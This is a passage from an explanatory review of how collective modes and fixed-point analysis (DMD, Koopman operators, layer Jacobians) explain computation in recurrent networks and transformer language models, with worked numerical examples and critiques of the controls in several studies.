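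X = [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.3]] and Y = [[0.6, 0.45], [0.3, 0.36]]

The first pair says that A turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.3), so (0.6, 0.3) is the first column of A. From the second pair, 0.6 times the first column plus 0.3 times the second must equal (0.45, 0.36). The second column is therefore (0.3, 0.6), and

A = [[0.6, 0.3], [0.3, 0.6]]

This is exactly W, the network's weight matrix, and its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.3.

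DMD can recover only the modes that appear in the recording. If the network starts at (1, 1), the difference between its two values is always zero. The same formula then gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, because the recording contains no information about the second mode.

**Rank truncation.** In a large network there are often more neurons than recorded pairs. DMD can then usually fit the data perfectly, even if the data are random numbers, and it returns as many modes as there are pairs. To prevent this, researchers first compress the states to r coordinates. They write X as UΣVᵀ, the singular value decomposition, which is PCA without subtracting the average. They keep the r directions with the largest singular values and fit

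Ã = Uᵣᵀ Y Vᵣ Σᵣ⁻¹

a matrix with only r rows and r columns. *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024) describes the usual way to choose r, which is to see how quickly the singular values fall. This brings back PCA's weakness. In the example with "yes" and "no" answers, r = 1 would discard the only direction that affects the answer before DMD had even begun.

**Delay embedding.** Sometimes the recording leaves out part of what determines the next state. Suppose we record one quantity that repeats the sequence 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. DMD fits a single number that multiplies each value to give the next, and the best fit over a full cycle is 0.5. The fitted pattern therefore halves at every step, while the real one never fades. The fit fails because 0.5 is followed by −0.5 when the quantity is falling and by 1 when it is rising, so the current value alone doesn't determine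 the next.

Tu and colleagues analyse this failure and repair it by treating two successive values as one state. In our sequence each value equals the previous one minus the one before that, so

(zₖ, zₖ₊₁) → (zₖ₊₁, zₖ₊₁ − zₖ)

is an exact linear rule. Its eigenvalues are ½ ± 0.87i. Their size is 1, so the pattern neither grows nor fades, and their angle is 60 degrees per step, so it repeats every six steps. Adding earlier or later values to the state in this way is called delay embedding.

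**Noise.** Random measurement errors in Y tend to average out, but errors in X don't, and they make the fitted matrix too small. Dawson, Hemati and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise*, derived a formula for the bias. For a single mode it becomes

fitted eigenvalue ≈ true eigenvalue × (1 − noise variance / signal variance)

If the noise has a tenth of the signal's variance, an eigenvalue of 0.9 comes out as 0.81, and the mode appears to decay twice as fast as it does. A longer recording doesn't remove the bias. One remedy Dawson and colleagues propose is to run DMD backwards in time as well. The true backward eigenvalue is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the same bias lowers it to 1. Dividing the forward estimate by the backward one gives 0.81, whose square root is the true eigenvalue, 0.9.

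This matters most for brain recordings and laboratory experiments. Researchers can read an artificial network's activations almost exactly, so a poor choice of r or a missing variable is a greater risk there.

### The Koopman operator

DMD fits a linear rule, but trained networks are non-linear. The mathematician Bernard Koopman provided a reason in 1931 to think that the approach could still work. Instead of following a system's state, he followed measurements of the state. Let F now be the rule that produces the next state, and let g be any measurement, such as the activation of one neuron or its square. The Koopman operator K turns g into the same measurement taken one step later:

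(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even when F is not. Adding two measurements and then waiting one step gives the same result as waiting one step and then adding them. An eigenfunction of K is a measurement φ that one step only rescales, so φ(F(x)) = λφ(x). Each eigenfunction is a mode coordinate, and it need not be a weighted sum of neurons.

For example, take the non-linear rule

next x₁ = 0.9 x₁

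next x₂ = 0.5 x₂ + 0.31 x₁²

No matrix acting on x₁ and x₂ alone reproduces it. But the next value of x₁² is 0.81 x₁², so the three measurements x₁, x₂ and x₁² follow an exact linear rule. One eigenfunction is x₂ − x₁², which halves at every step. Ordinary DMD would miss this eigenfunction because it uses only the neurons' values as measurements, but it would find it if x₁² were added to the state.

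Choosing which measurements to add is the hard part. A general non-linear system needs infinitely many, and *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021) describes the search for a good finite set as a central open problem. One option is to add delayed values. *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman* (2018) proves that, for certain systems, a particular set of delayed values is the best possible finite choice.

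Networks with several attractors pose a more serious problem. A linear system has either one isolated fixed point or a whole line or larger space of them, so it can't have exactly three. Under mild conditions, three attractors also can't be mapped to separate points on such a line. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) proved in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* that, under these conditions, any finite set of continuous coordinates that evolve linearly gives all the attractors the same values, so the coordinates can't distinguish one stored memory from another.

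The reason is roughly that in a linear system that settles down, the final state depends continuously on the starting state. In a network with two memories, a tiny change in the starting state at the border between them switches the final state from one memory to the other. Continuous coordinates can't reproduce that jump unless both memories have the same coordinates. Discontinuous coordinates allow exceptions, and other mathematicians have constructed a smooth system to which the result doesn't apply because the system violates its conditions. Liu and colleagues also showed that as data become more plentiful and more closely spaced in time, coordinates learned from them come closer to being the same for both memories.

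A single DMD fit to a network with several memories will probably fail to separate them. Fitting a separate rule around each memory's attractor avoids this, but then no single set of modes describes the whole network.

### Layer Jacobians

A transformer usually has different weights in every layer, so it has no single update rule whose fixed points researchers could look for. They can still ask how each layer treats a small disturbance. If h_ℓ is a token's residual stream before layer ℓ, the layer's Jacobian is

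J_ℓ = ∂h_{ℓ+1} / ∂h_ℓ

Each column of a layer's Jacobian matrix gives the change in the layer's output per unit change in one number of its input. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes these matrices in full for three language models.

The result holds for small disturbances around one input, and a different input sentence gives a different matrix. DMD can also run across layers, giving one average rule for all the inputs in the data. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, prefer DMD for this reason when describing how a model processes a whole topic. Averaging Jacobians is another option, but it can hide what they do. For example, the average of a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right is a matrix of zeros.

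A Jacobian has singular values as well as eigenvalues. The largest singular value is the most by which the layer can lengthen any disturbance, whatever direction the disturbance has afterwards. Singular values are never negative or complex, so they contain no information about rotation. Compare

[[0, −0.9], [0.9, 0]] and [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.9]]

Both matrices shrink every disturbance to 0.9 of its length, so all their singular values are 0.9. But the first also rotates the disturbance by 90 degrees, so its eigenvalues are the complex pair 0.9i and −0.9i.

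For the two-neuron network, the eigenvalues and singular values are the same, 0.9 and 0.3, because its modes are at right angles to each other. Mathematicians call a matrix with this property normal. Most matrices are non-normal, and their eigenvalues can be misleading. Take a different pair of neurons, with

J = [[0.8, 2], [0, 0.5]]

Neuron 2 acts strongly on neuron 1, but neuron 1 doesn't act on neuron 2. The eigenvalues of J are 0.8 and 0.5, so both modes shrink at every step. We disturb neuron 2 by 1 and apply J repeatedly.

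| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Length of the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.25 | 2.61 |
| 3 | 2.58 | 0.125 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 0.031 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.71 |

The disturbance more than doubles in size before it fades. The two modes, (1, 0) and (1, −0.15), point in almost the same direction, so the disturbance (0, 1) is about 6.67 times the first minus 6.67 times the second. These two large terms nearly cancel at the start, but after one step their coefficients have shrunk to 5.33 and 3.33, so they cancel less completely.

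The mode with eigenvalue 0.8 is a pattern in neuron 1 only. But its coordinate is x₁ + 6.67x₂, so a push on neuron 2 affects the mode about 6.67 times as much as an equal push on neuron 1. In a non-normal network, the neurons where a mode is visible may not be the ones that drive it most strongly.

The eigenvalues also don't depend on the connection from neuron 2 to neuron 1. If its weight were 200 instead of 2, they would still be 0.8 and 0.5. One measure that does depend on it is Henrici's departure from normality:

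δ(J) = √(‖J‖² − Σ|λᵢ|²) / ‖J‖

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. It is 0 for a normal matrix and approaches 1 as one-way connections dominate. For this example it is 0.90. To test whether such connections matter in a language model, Fernando and Guitchounts split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a one-way part (a step called Schur decomposition). They then scaled the one-way part up or down while keeping the eigenvalues the same. In our example, that would mean changing the 2 and leaving the 0.8 and 0.5 alone.

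Brief growth matters more in a transformer than in a recurrent network, because a transformer has only a few dozen layers and may produce its output before the growth has died away. To find the joint effect of successive layers, researchers have to multiply the layers' Jacobians and analyse the product. They can't find this effect by multiplying the eigenvalues of each layer. For example, suppose one layer has the Jacobian [[0, 0], [2, 0]] and the next has [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. All the eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, yet together the two layers multiply a disturbance of neuron 1 by 4.

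### Controls for a claimed mode

All four methods return an answer for almost any network, even one with no useful modes. PCA always finds a direction of greatest variance, and every square matrix has eigenvalues. A claimed mode should therefore pass further tests.

The first is prediction on data left out of the fit. Predicting many steps ahead is harder than predicting one, because errors accumulate, and it is closer to what "a rule of its own" means. JSLDS had to pass this harder test when it simulated whole runs.

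The predictions should also be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes. Successive layers of a transformer add to the same residual stream, so the state after a layer resembles the state before it. On five topics, Kayal and Dashti found that DMD predicted the next layer's state with an average error of 19.0% of its size. Predicting no change gave an error of 24.5%, so DMD cut the error by about a fifth. Their other measure, "variance explained", is 1 minus the squared error, so even an error of 24.5% counts as 94% explained. Another useful baseline is a description that ignores the order of the states, such as PCA. Kayal and Dashti did not make this comparison, and they acknowledge that such a description might sort topics just as well.

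An untrained network shows what the architecture produces without any learning. For one of their models, Fernando and Guitchounts analysed a copy saved before training, which had the same layers but random weights. Such a control is needed to interpret their finding that about 98% of the eigenvalues in their averaged Jacobians come in complex pairs, which they take to mean that trained transformers process information through rotation at every depth. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too, and the high percentage alone is not evidence that training produced anything.

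The last test is an intervention. If we add 0.1 to both neurons of the two-neuron network, their sum should rise by 0.2, and this extra amount should shrink to 0.18 and then 0.162 over the next two steps. The difference between the neurons should evolve as it would have without the change. In a trained network, researchers can make the same kind of prediction and check whether pushing the activity along a mode changes the output more than an equally large push in a random direction. Kayal and Dashti ran no interventions on their modes, so they say they can't establish whether the model relies on those modes.

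## What have collective modes explained in recurrent networks?

Collective modes have explained more in recurrent networks than in any other kind of network, partly because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. Another reason is that many of the usual tasks are simple enough that we can say in advance what information any solution has to store.

### Memories, oscillations and averages

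Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory is the simplest case. Each of the network's three inputs is usually zero, with pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each of the three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network must be able to store any of eight combinations of signs.

Of the 26 fixed points in this 1,000-neuron network, eight are attractors, one for each combination. Two have four growing modes each and no obvious use. The other 16 are saddles with one growing mode and 999 decaying ones. States near one of these saddles move away from it along a single line, towards one memory or another. An input pulse therefore only has to push the state past a saddle, and the network then moves to the new memory without further input.

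To test this, Sussillo and Barak took one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and increased the size of the pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. The state passed closer and closer to the saddle, until a large enough pulse carried it to the new memory. Sussillo and Barak had specified only the outputs, and training produced the attractors and saddles, whereas Hopfield had chosen his connections to make the stored patterns stable.

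Fixed points can also help explain activity that never settles. A second network, with 200 neurons, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each input, the network had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with one pair of growing modes whose speed of rotation closely matched the required frequency. The modes don't explain the height of the wave, though. A growing linear mode would spiral outwards forever, so non-linear effects must keep the oscillation at a constant size.

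A third network, with 100 neurons, had to output the average of the last two pulses it received, so it had to remember two numbers. Its slow points form a plane, with two modes that hardly change and 98 that decay quickly. Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with linear rules, always using the rule from the nearest of 2,000 slow points. The mean squared error was about 11 times larger when moving the older value to its new place in memory than when storing the new pulse.

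### Ignoring an input without blocking it

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to watch dots that differed in motion and colour. The monkeys looked at one of two targets to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, and a cue indicated which to report. The correct answer for the same dots could therefore change with the cue.

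In recordings from the area that adds up the evidence, strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore shifted the population's activity further than moderate motion that it was supposed to report, yet had almost no effect on the choice. So for motion, the recordings didn't fit many neuroscientists' expectation that the brain would filter out the irrelevant signal before it reached this area.

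Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task, giving it unfiltered motion, colour and context signals. Its fixed points form two lines, one for each context, and each line ends in two attractors that represent the two choices. Along a line, one mode neither grows nor decays and all the others decay quickly, so the state stays where the evidence has pushed it. This arrangement, called a line attractor, stores a running total of the evidence as a position along the line.

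Motion and colour both push the state partly along the line and partly off it, in either context. The contexts differ in what happens after the push. A made-up example shows how this can work. Let p be the position along the line and d the distance off it, with the update rule

next p = p + c d

next d = 0.5 d

where c is 0.5 in the motion context and −0.5 in the colour context. Suppose a pulse of motion adds 1 to both p and d.

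| Step | p, motion context | p, colour context | d, both contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The same pulse ends up moving the state by 2 in one context and by 0 in the other. In general, the lasting movement is the pulse's effect on p plus 2c times its effect on d. The weights (1, 2c), which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, determine how much of any pulse the network keeps. A colour pulse that adds 1 to p and subtracts 1 from d has a lasting effect only in the colour context.

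This is the non-normal behaviour described earlier. The line is the pattern in which the mode appears, and the selection vector gives the weights in the mode's coordinate. The trained network's connections are the same in both contexts, but the context signal moves the state to a region where the neurons respond differently. This changes the Jacobian, as changing c does in the example.

Mante and colleagues tested the account by starting the network at its fixed points and giving it very brief pulses. The linear rules predicted the resulting movements well. The network also reproduced the main features of the monkeys' recordings. The one clear difference was that the motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared in the monkeys but not in the network. In one monkey, the colour results were too unclear to rule out filtering.

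### Counting words in reviews

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied fixed-point analysis to four types of recurrent network trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, using three collections of reviews.

The main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps, trained on Yelp reviews. Its roughly 500 approximate fixed points lie along a curve. The slowest mode there takes about 1,000 words to fall to 37% of its strength (its time constant), and the next two take about 100. Over an average review of 175 words, the slowest mode keeps about 84% of its strength and the next two keep about 17%. "Amazing" pushes the state one way along the curve, "horrible" pushes it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it, so the network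 in effect adds up the good and bad words.

When Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with the linear rule at the nearest fixed point, the error after one word was about 10%. The errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified much worse than the LSTM. They do not report how much worse. A linear model trained from scratch, however, was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task itself needs little non-linear computation.

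We can also compare the networks with a "bag-of-words" model, which gives each word a fixed score and ignores the order.

| Accuracy | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.4% | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| LSTM | 95.1% | 86.9% | 80.1% |
| GRU (another gated network) | 95.8% | 86.9% | 80.3% |

On Yelp, adding up word scores achieves about 98% of the LSTM's accuracy. This supports the account of what the network does, but it doesn't measure how well the extracted modes work by themselves. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model performs better than either network.

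Adding up a fixed score for each word can't account for phrases like "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for what the line attractor didn't explain. When they shuffled the words of each Yelp review, a GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, close to that of a bag-of-words model. They also measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next word. "Not" and "extremely" were among the words with large effects, as were some less obvious words, such as "two" and "poisoning".

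These words push the state off the line for about five to ten steps. While the state is off the line, the network responds differently to the words that follow. After "not", for example, a negative word makes the prediction more positive. Two directions capture 96.2% of the variation among these displaced states, but neither appears in the first two principal components of the network's activity. As in the earlier "yes" and "no" example, PCA misses directions that have little variance but a large effect on the answer.

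Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also trained networks on an artificial language with modifiers that act like "not" and "extremely". Removing the next word's effect within the corresponding directions removed the modifiers' influence. For real reviews, they added simple context effects to the bag-of-words model and recovered more than 90% of the GRU's gain over the plain version. This is strong evidence because the improved model runs without the network. However, the GRU's gain over the plain model is small, about 2.5 percentage points for the Yelp GRU in the table.

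According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors for N classes form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions. This is the line for two classes, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four.

### One network, fifteen tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each network on 15 tasks, with an extra input indicating the current task. In one task, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction as input, stores it through a delay and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction.

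Directions form a circle, and the network stores each one as a point on a ring of fixed points. During the delay, the ring lies in dimensions of the network's activity that the output weights don't read out, so the network can store a direction without responding. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates toward dimensions that the output weights do read out.

To find out whether this was one ring or two, Driscoll and colleagues blended the delay input into the response input in steps of 5% and searched for fixed points at each step. The ring was present throughout and moved smoothly. They also blended the inputs for MemoryPro and MemoryAnti and found that these tasks share a ring too. They call such reusable arrangements dynamical motifs. Networks nearly ten times larger also shared motifs, so a lack of neurons doesn't explain the reuse.

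They then grouped the neurons of a 128-neuron network by the parts of the tasks in which their activity varied most, and silenced some of these groups. Silencing one group harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the fixed points barely moved while the stimulus was on, but the ring no longer turned properly during the response. Silencing another group disrupted MemoryAnti but left the fixed points for MemoryPro almost unchanged. The motifs explain an earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that this kind of damage affects related tasks together.

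These lesions depended on the network's neurons having only positive outputs. Driscoll and colleagues found similar structure in networks whose neurons can also have negative outputs, but there it was spread across directions that didn't line up with groups of neurons, so silencing neurons would be a poor way to isolate a motif. Even in the network with only positive outputs, the boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, and two of the six example lesions combined neighbouring groups.

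Driscoll and colleagues tested the motifs more directly with a learning experiment. They trained a network on tasks other than MemoryAnti, froze its connections, and then trained only the input that signals MemoryAnti. The network learned MemoryAnti about as fast after training on two tasks that together contain the necessary motifs as after training on all 14 other tasks. Networks without the motif for reversing a direction learned the task much more slowly or not at all.

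In the blending method, a smooth path between two sets of fixed points is evidence that the tasks share a motif, but a sudden jump doesn't prove that they don't, because a different path might be smooth. Fixed-point analysis suits these 15 tasks because their inputs stay constant within each phase, but it might not suit a task such as tracking a moving target. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) uses the same 15 tasks to evaluate models that infer a network's dynamics from its activity.

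### Building the modes into the connections

In all these examples, researchers trained a network and then searched for its modes. Francesca Mastrogiuseppe and Srdjan Ostojic (2018), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics, and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, started instead from connections that restrict which modes are possible. In a rank-one network, the connection from neuron j to neuron i is mᵢnⱼ/N, where N is the number of neurons and m and n are two lists with one number per neuron. Leaving out the random connections that they also include, and any outside input, each neuron follows

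rate of change of xᵢ = −xᵢ + mᵢ × (1/N) Σ nⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

where tanh is a smooth function that keeps every output between −1 and 1. The sum is the same for every neuron, so the connections can push the state only along the pattern m. Any other activity fades, leaving xᵢ = κmᵢ for some number κ. Substituting this gives an equation in one variable:

rate of change of κ = −κ + (1/N) Σ nⱼ tanh(κmⱼ)

Here κ is the mode coordinate, and the equation is exact once the other activity has gone. For example, let every mᵢ be 1 or −1, and let nᵢ = g mᵢ for some number g. The equation becomes

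rate of change of κ = −κ + g tanh(κ)

If g is 0.5, the only fixed point is κ = 0, and all activity dies away. If g is 2, that point is unstable and there are attractors at about κ = ±1.92, so the network stores one bit, however many neurons it has. Hopfield's recipe also gives rank-one connections when it stores one pattern, but three independent patterns give rank-three connections, and the activity then takes three coordinates to describe.

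The list m determines where the stored activity appears, and the list n determines which inputs affect it. If g is 1 and the activity is small, tanh(x) is close to x, and a brief input has a lasting effect proportional to the input's sum weighted by n. So n acts as a selection vector and m as the direction of a line attractor.

The calculation works because the connections have a special form. If a network is trained without that restriction, its connections may not have this form, and its modes may then be only approximate.

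### How much do solutions to one task differ?

If every training run produced different modes, each of these explanations would apply to only one network. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine wave and a version of Mante and colleagues' task. They trained every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four penalties on large weights from 30 random starts.

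The study first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. The results depended strongly on the architecture and activation function. Trained networks whose activation function sets negative values to zero were, on average, more similar to untrained networks of the same kind than to trained networks that use tanh. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that two networks compute in the same way.

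The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times just beside every fixed point and recorded where the state went. The resulting maps were very similar across architectures. But the comparison required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so they discarded the networks with an unusual number, which made up less than 10% of the total. The discarded networks may have included some of the most unusual solutions.

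For the context task, the arrangement varied with the activation function. The number of modes varied with the architecture, with the simplest recurrent networks using one mode to add up evidence and gated networks using many. All of them accumulated evidence through modes that barely decay, so the claim that they share a solution holds for the general strategy but not for every detail.

The training examples also affect which dynamics a network learns. Mante and colleagues trained a network without noise and only on strong signals, so the task did not require adding up evidence for long. The network developed a saddle point between the two choices instead of a line attractor, but it still selected inputs in the same way, with a selection vector that changed with the context.

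Later work shows that even networks with a line attractor can select inputs differently. In the linear approximation, according to *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, a pulse's lasting effect is s·i, where s is the selection vector and i is the pulse's immediate effect on the activity. For the outcome to depend on context, this product must differ between contexts 1 and 2. We can write the difference as

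s₁·i₁ − s₂·i₂ = (s₁ − s₂)·(i₁ + i₂)/2 + (i₁ − i₂)·(s₁ + s₂)/2

The first term comes from a change in the selection vector, as in Mante and colleagues' network. The second comes from a change in the input's effect on the activity. Many mixtures of the two give the same total, so behaviour alone can't show which a network uses. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025) uses low-rank networks to look for evidence that could distinguish these mixtures. It describes research in rats that suggests the mechanism may vary between individuals and that found existing brain recordings could not distinguish the possibilities.

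The same uncertainty applies to the monkey recordings. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models to activity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex. A model in which context changed the recurrent dynamics fitted as well as one in which it slightly changed the inputs. The selection vector is therefore only one possible explanation of the monkeys' prefrontal activity, though it is well tested in the artificial network.

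## Do language models have collective modes?

A recurrent network can run for any number of steps, so its state has time to settle. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, from 6 to about 100. Each layer has its own weights, so it may change a state that the previous layer left alone. Strictly speaking, a language model can't have attractors across its layers, because nearby states return to an attractor only if the same rule acts on them repeatedly. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) therefore uses finite-time versions of these ideas, such as how much a small difference between two states grows over a given number of layers.

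Farid describes a language model as running on three clocks: its layers, the steps of its training, and the tokens it generates. For each clock, the paper goes through fifteen concepts from the study of dynamics and records whether researchers have proved, measured or only conjectured that the concept applies. Six of the fifteen entries for layers are empty, including those for repeating cycles and saddle points.

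Generation looks more promising because it reuses the same weights for every token. However, its state is the whole text, which keeps growing and so never returns to an earlier value. Therefore, only the most recent tokens of generated text can fall into an attractor.

### One linear rule for every layer

Kayal and Dashti asked how well one linear rule could describe all the layers of a model. They took 100 questions from each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and recorded the model's state after every layer. For each subject, they used dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) to fit one matrix with 100 modes. The same matrix had to predict the steps from layer 5 to layer 6 and from layer 30 to layer 31.

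Its accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 36 layers, depends strongly on depth.

| Step | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

A prediction of all zeros would score 0, so the rule fails completely at the first step. All seven models in the study, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, were close to linear in the middle and much less linear at both ends.

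The 0.99 is less impressive because successive states are similar anyway. The rule's average error was only about a fifth lower than the error from predicting no change. Kayal and Dashti report the no-change error only as an average over all layers, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.99 comes from a shared rule and how much from each middle layer adding little to the stream.

They also tried a non-linear version of DMD and concluded that a linear rule is enough. The non-linear version's best error was 0.64, far worse than the 0.245 from predicting no change, so the comparison shows only that this particular method failed. A better non-linear method might still beat the linear rule.

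The modes carry information about the topic. Kayal and Dashti took the 50 modes that contribute most to the model's activity on a subject and treated the subspace they span as the subject's fingerprint. They compared fingerprints by the angles between the subspaces. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category (such as humanities or social sciences) 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. The other models scored between 63% and 74%. When they split each subject's questions in half and computed a fingerprint from each half, a half's closest match among all 57 subjects was the other half of the same subject 97% of the time.

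It is less clear that the dynamics are responsible for this. The category match is 44% with one mode per subject, 65% with ten and 72% with thirty, so a handful of modes is not enough. All 100 modes also give 72%, but the choice of modes then no longer matters, because together they span everything the fitted rule can output, whatever their eigenvalues. However many modes the fingerprint includes, it doesn't use their eigenvalues, so it shows where a subject's activity goes but not how quickly each mode grows or fades. This strengthens the suspicion that a description without the order of the layers would sort the subjects equally well.

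The same doubt applies to Kayal and Dashti's most interesting cases. Econometrics, computer security and college computer science all had machine learning among their three nearest neighbours, although the names of these subjects are not especially close in meaning. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model applies a shared kind of quantitative reasoning to them, but the questions may simply use similar words.

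### How a small disturbance passes through the layers

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for three models from their weights. In a 2025 paper, they had measured how fast a state moves from layer to layer, according to Kayal and Dashti. A Jacobian shows which patterns grow and which disappear, at least for small disturbances, whereas speed alone does not.

They multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to find how a disturbance at one layer affects the final state, and measured how many directions survive. Their measure, the effective rank, starts from the singular values σᵢ of the product:

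pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Values of 3 and 1 give about 1.4, because 90% of the squared size is in one direction.

In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. So if we nudge the input to the first layer in a random direction, the change in the final state will be mostly a mixture of about seven patterns. The effective rank for all 42 layers of Gemma 4 E4B is 5.9.

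Training produces most of this narrowing. Over all layers, the effective rank is about 326 in an untrained copy of OLMo 3 7B and about 42 in the trained model. That is a fall by a factor of about eight, though Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as two orders of magnitude. They also kept only the 512 largest singular values in most of these calculations, so the true effective ranks may be considerably higher than the reported 436 and 326.

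They then tested whether the narrowing comes from the Jacobians' eigenvalues or from their one-way part, in which some patterns drive others without being driven back. In every layer, they removed the one-way part, doubled it, or replaced it with random numbers of the same overall size, and then recalculated the effective rank of the whole stack.

| | One-way part removed | As trained | One-way part doubled | Random replacement |
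|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 216 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 349 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | not reported |

(The trained values differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate calculation.)

The most informative control replaces the learned one-way connections with random ones of the same size. This widens the stack instead of narrowing it, so the learned arrangement of the connections must matter. In OLMo, removing the learned connections brings the effective rank almost back to its untrained value. In Llama, removing them leaves 45 directions out of 4,096, so the eigenvalues must also cause much of the narrowing.

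Fernando and Guitchounts's results don't establish their conclusion that the bottleneck limits how many independent features one run of the model can carry from input to output. They computed each Jacobian for a single token, without the attention that brings in information from the rest of the text. They also made these changes to Jacobians averaged over 1,000 passages, and different passages could use different sets of seven patterns. A direction that the later layers shrink may still carry information. All the changes in the table were to a linear approximation, and nobody ran the altered network to see whether it could still predict text.

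A more serious difficulty for collective modes is that one layer's strongest patterns are not the next layer's. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 directions in which each layer's output is strongest with the 64 directions to which the following layer responds most. In Llama, the two sets overlap no more than random directions would. If one subtracts the part of the stream that each layer simply passes on, the middle layers of trained OLMo show some coordination, but it reaches only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

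Farid found something similar in Pythia, a family of small models whose developers published copies saved during training. These measurements used 16 tokens at a time and included attention. Training made every layer stretch disturbances more, but the directions that successive layers stretched most became less aligned. One measure of this alignment is the logarithm of the whole stack's stretching, divided by the logarithm of the stretching it would have if each layer's most stretched output lined up with the direction the next layer stretches most. During training, this ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in a 70-million-parameter model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in a 160-million-parameter one.

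So a mode calculated for a single layer usually doesn't persist through the model. This is consistent with the narrowing. If every layer stretches some directions much more than others, these differences compound, and a few directions dominate the combined effect even though no single layer stretches those in particular.

The claim about rotation is weaker. Fernando and Guitchounts found 98% of eigenvalues in complex pairs, which is no more than a random matrix would have. They also counted any eigenvalue with an imaginary part above one millionth, so the percentage doesn't measure how far the patterns turn. Their untrained copy of OLMo provides better evidence. After its first layer, its eigenvalues cluster tightly near 1, so its patterns barely turn, whereas the trained model's eigenvalues spread widely around the complex plane. Training therefore does seem to add rotation.

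### Do states converge as they pass through the layers?

Several studies describe the layers of a language model as drawing related texts together. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, gave three small models 150 short prompts and averaged the states of each prompt's tokens at every layer. Among the prompts were groups about animals, vehicles and emotions. For each group they calculated

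convergence index = average distance to prompts outside the group − average distance within the group

The index peaked in the middle-to-late layers. It disappeared when prompts were assigned to groups at random and when the models were untrained. The paper calls this pattern "attractor-like".

This index can rise without any convergence. If a layer doubled the length of every state, all the distances and the index would double, but no prompt would have moved closer to its group relative to the others. States in a trained transformer often get longer with depth, so Farid divides out this growth before comparing layers. To show that a real grouping is also an attractor, researchers would have to disturb a state and see whether later layers bring it back.

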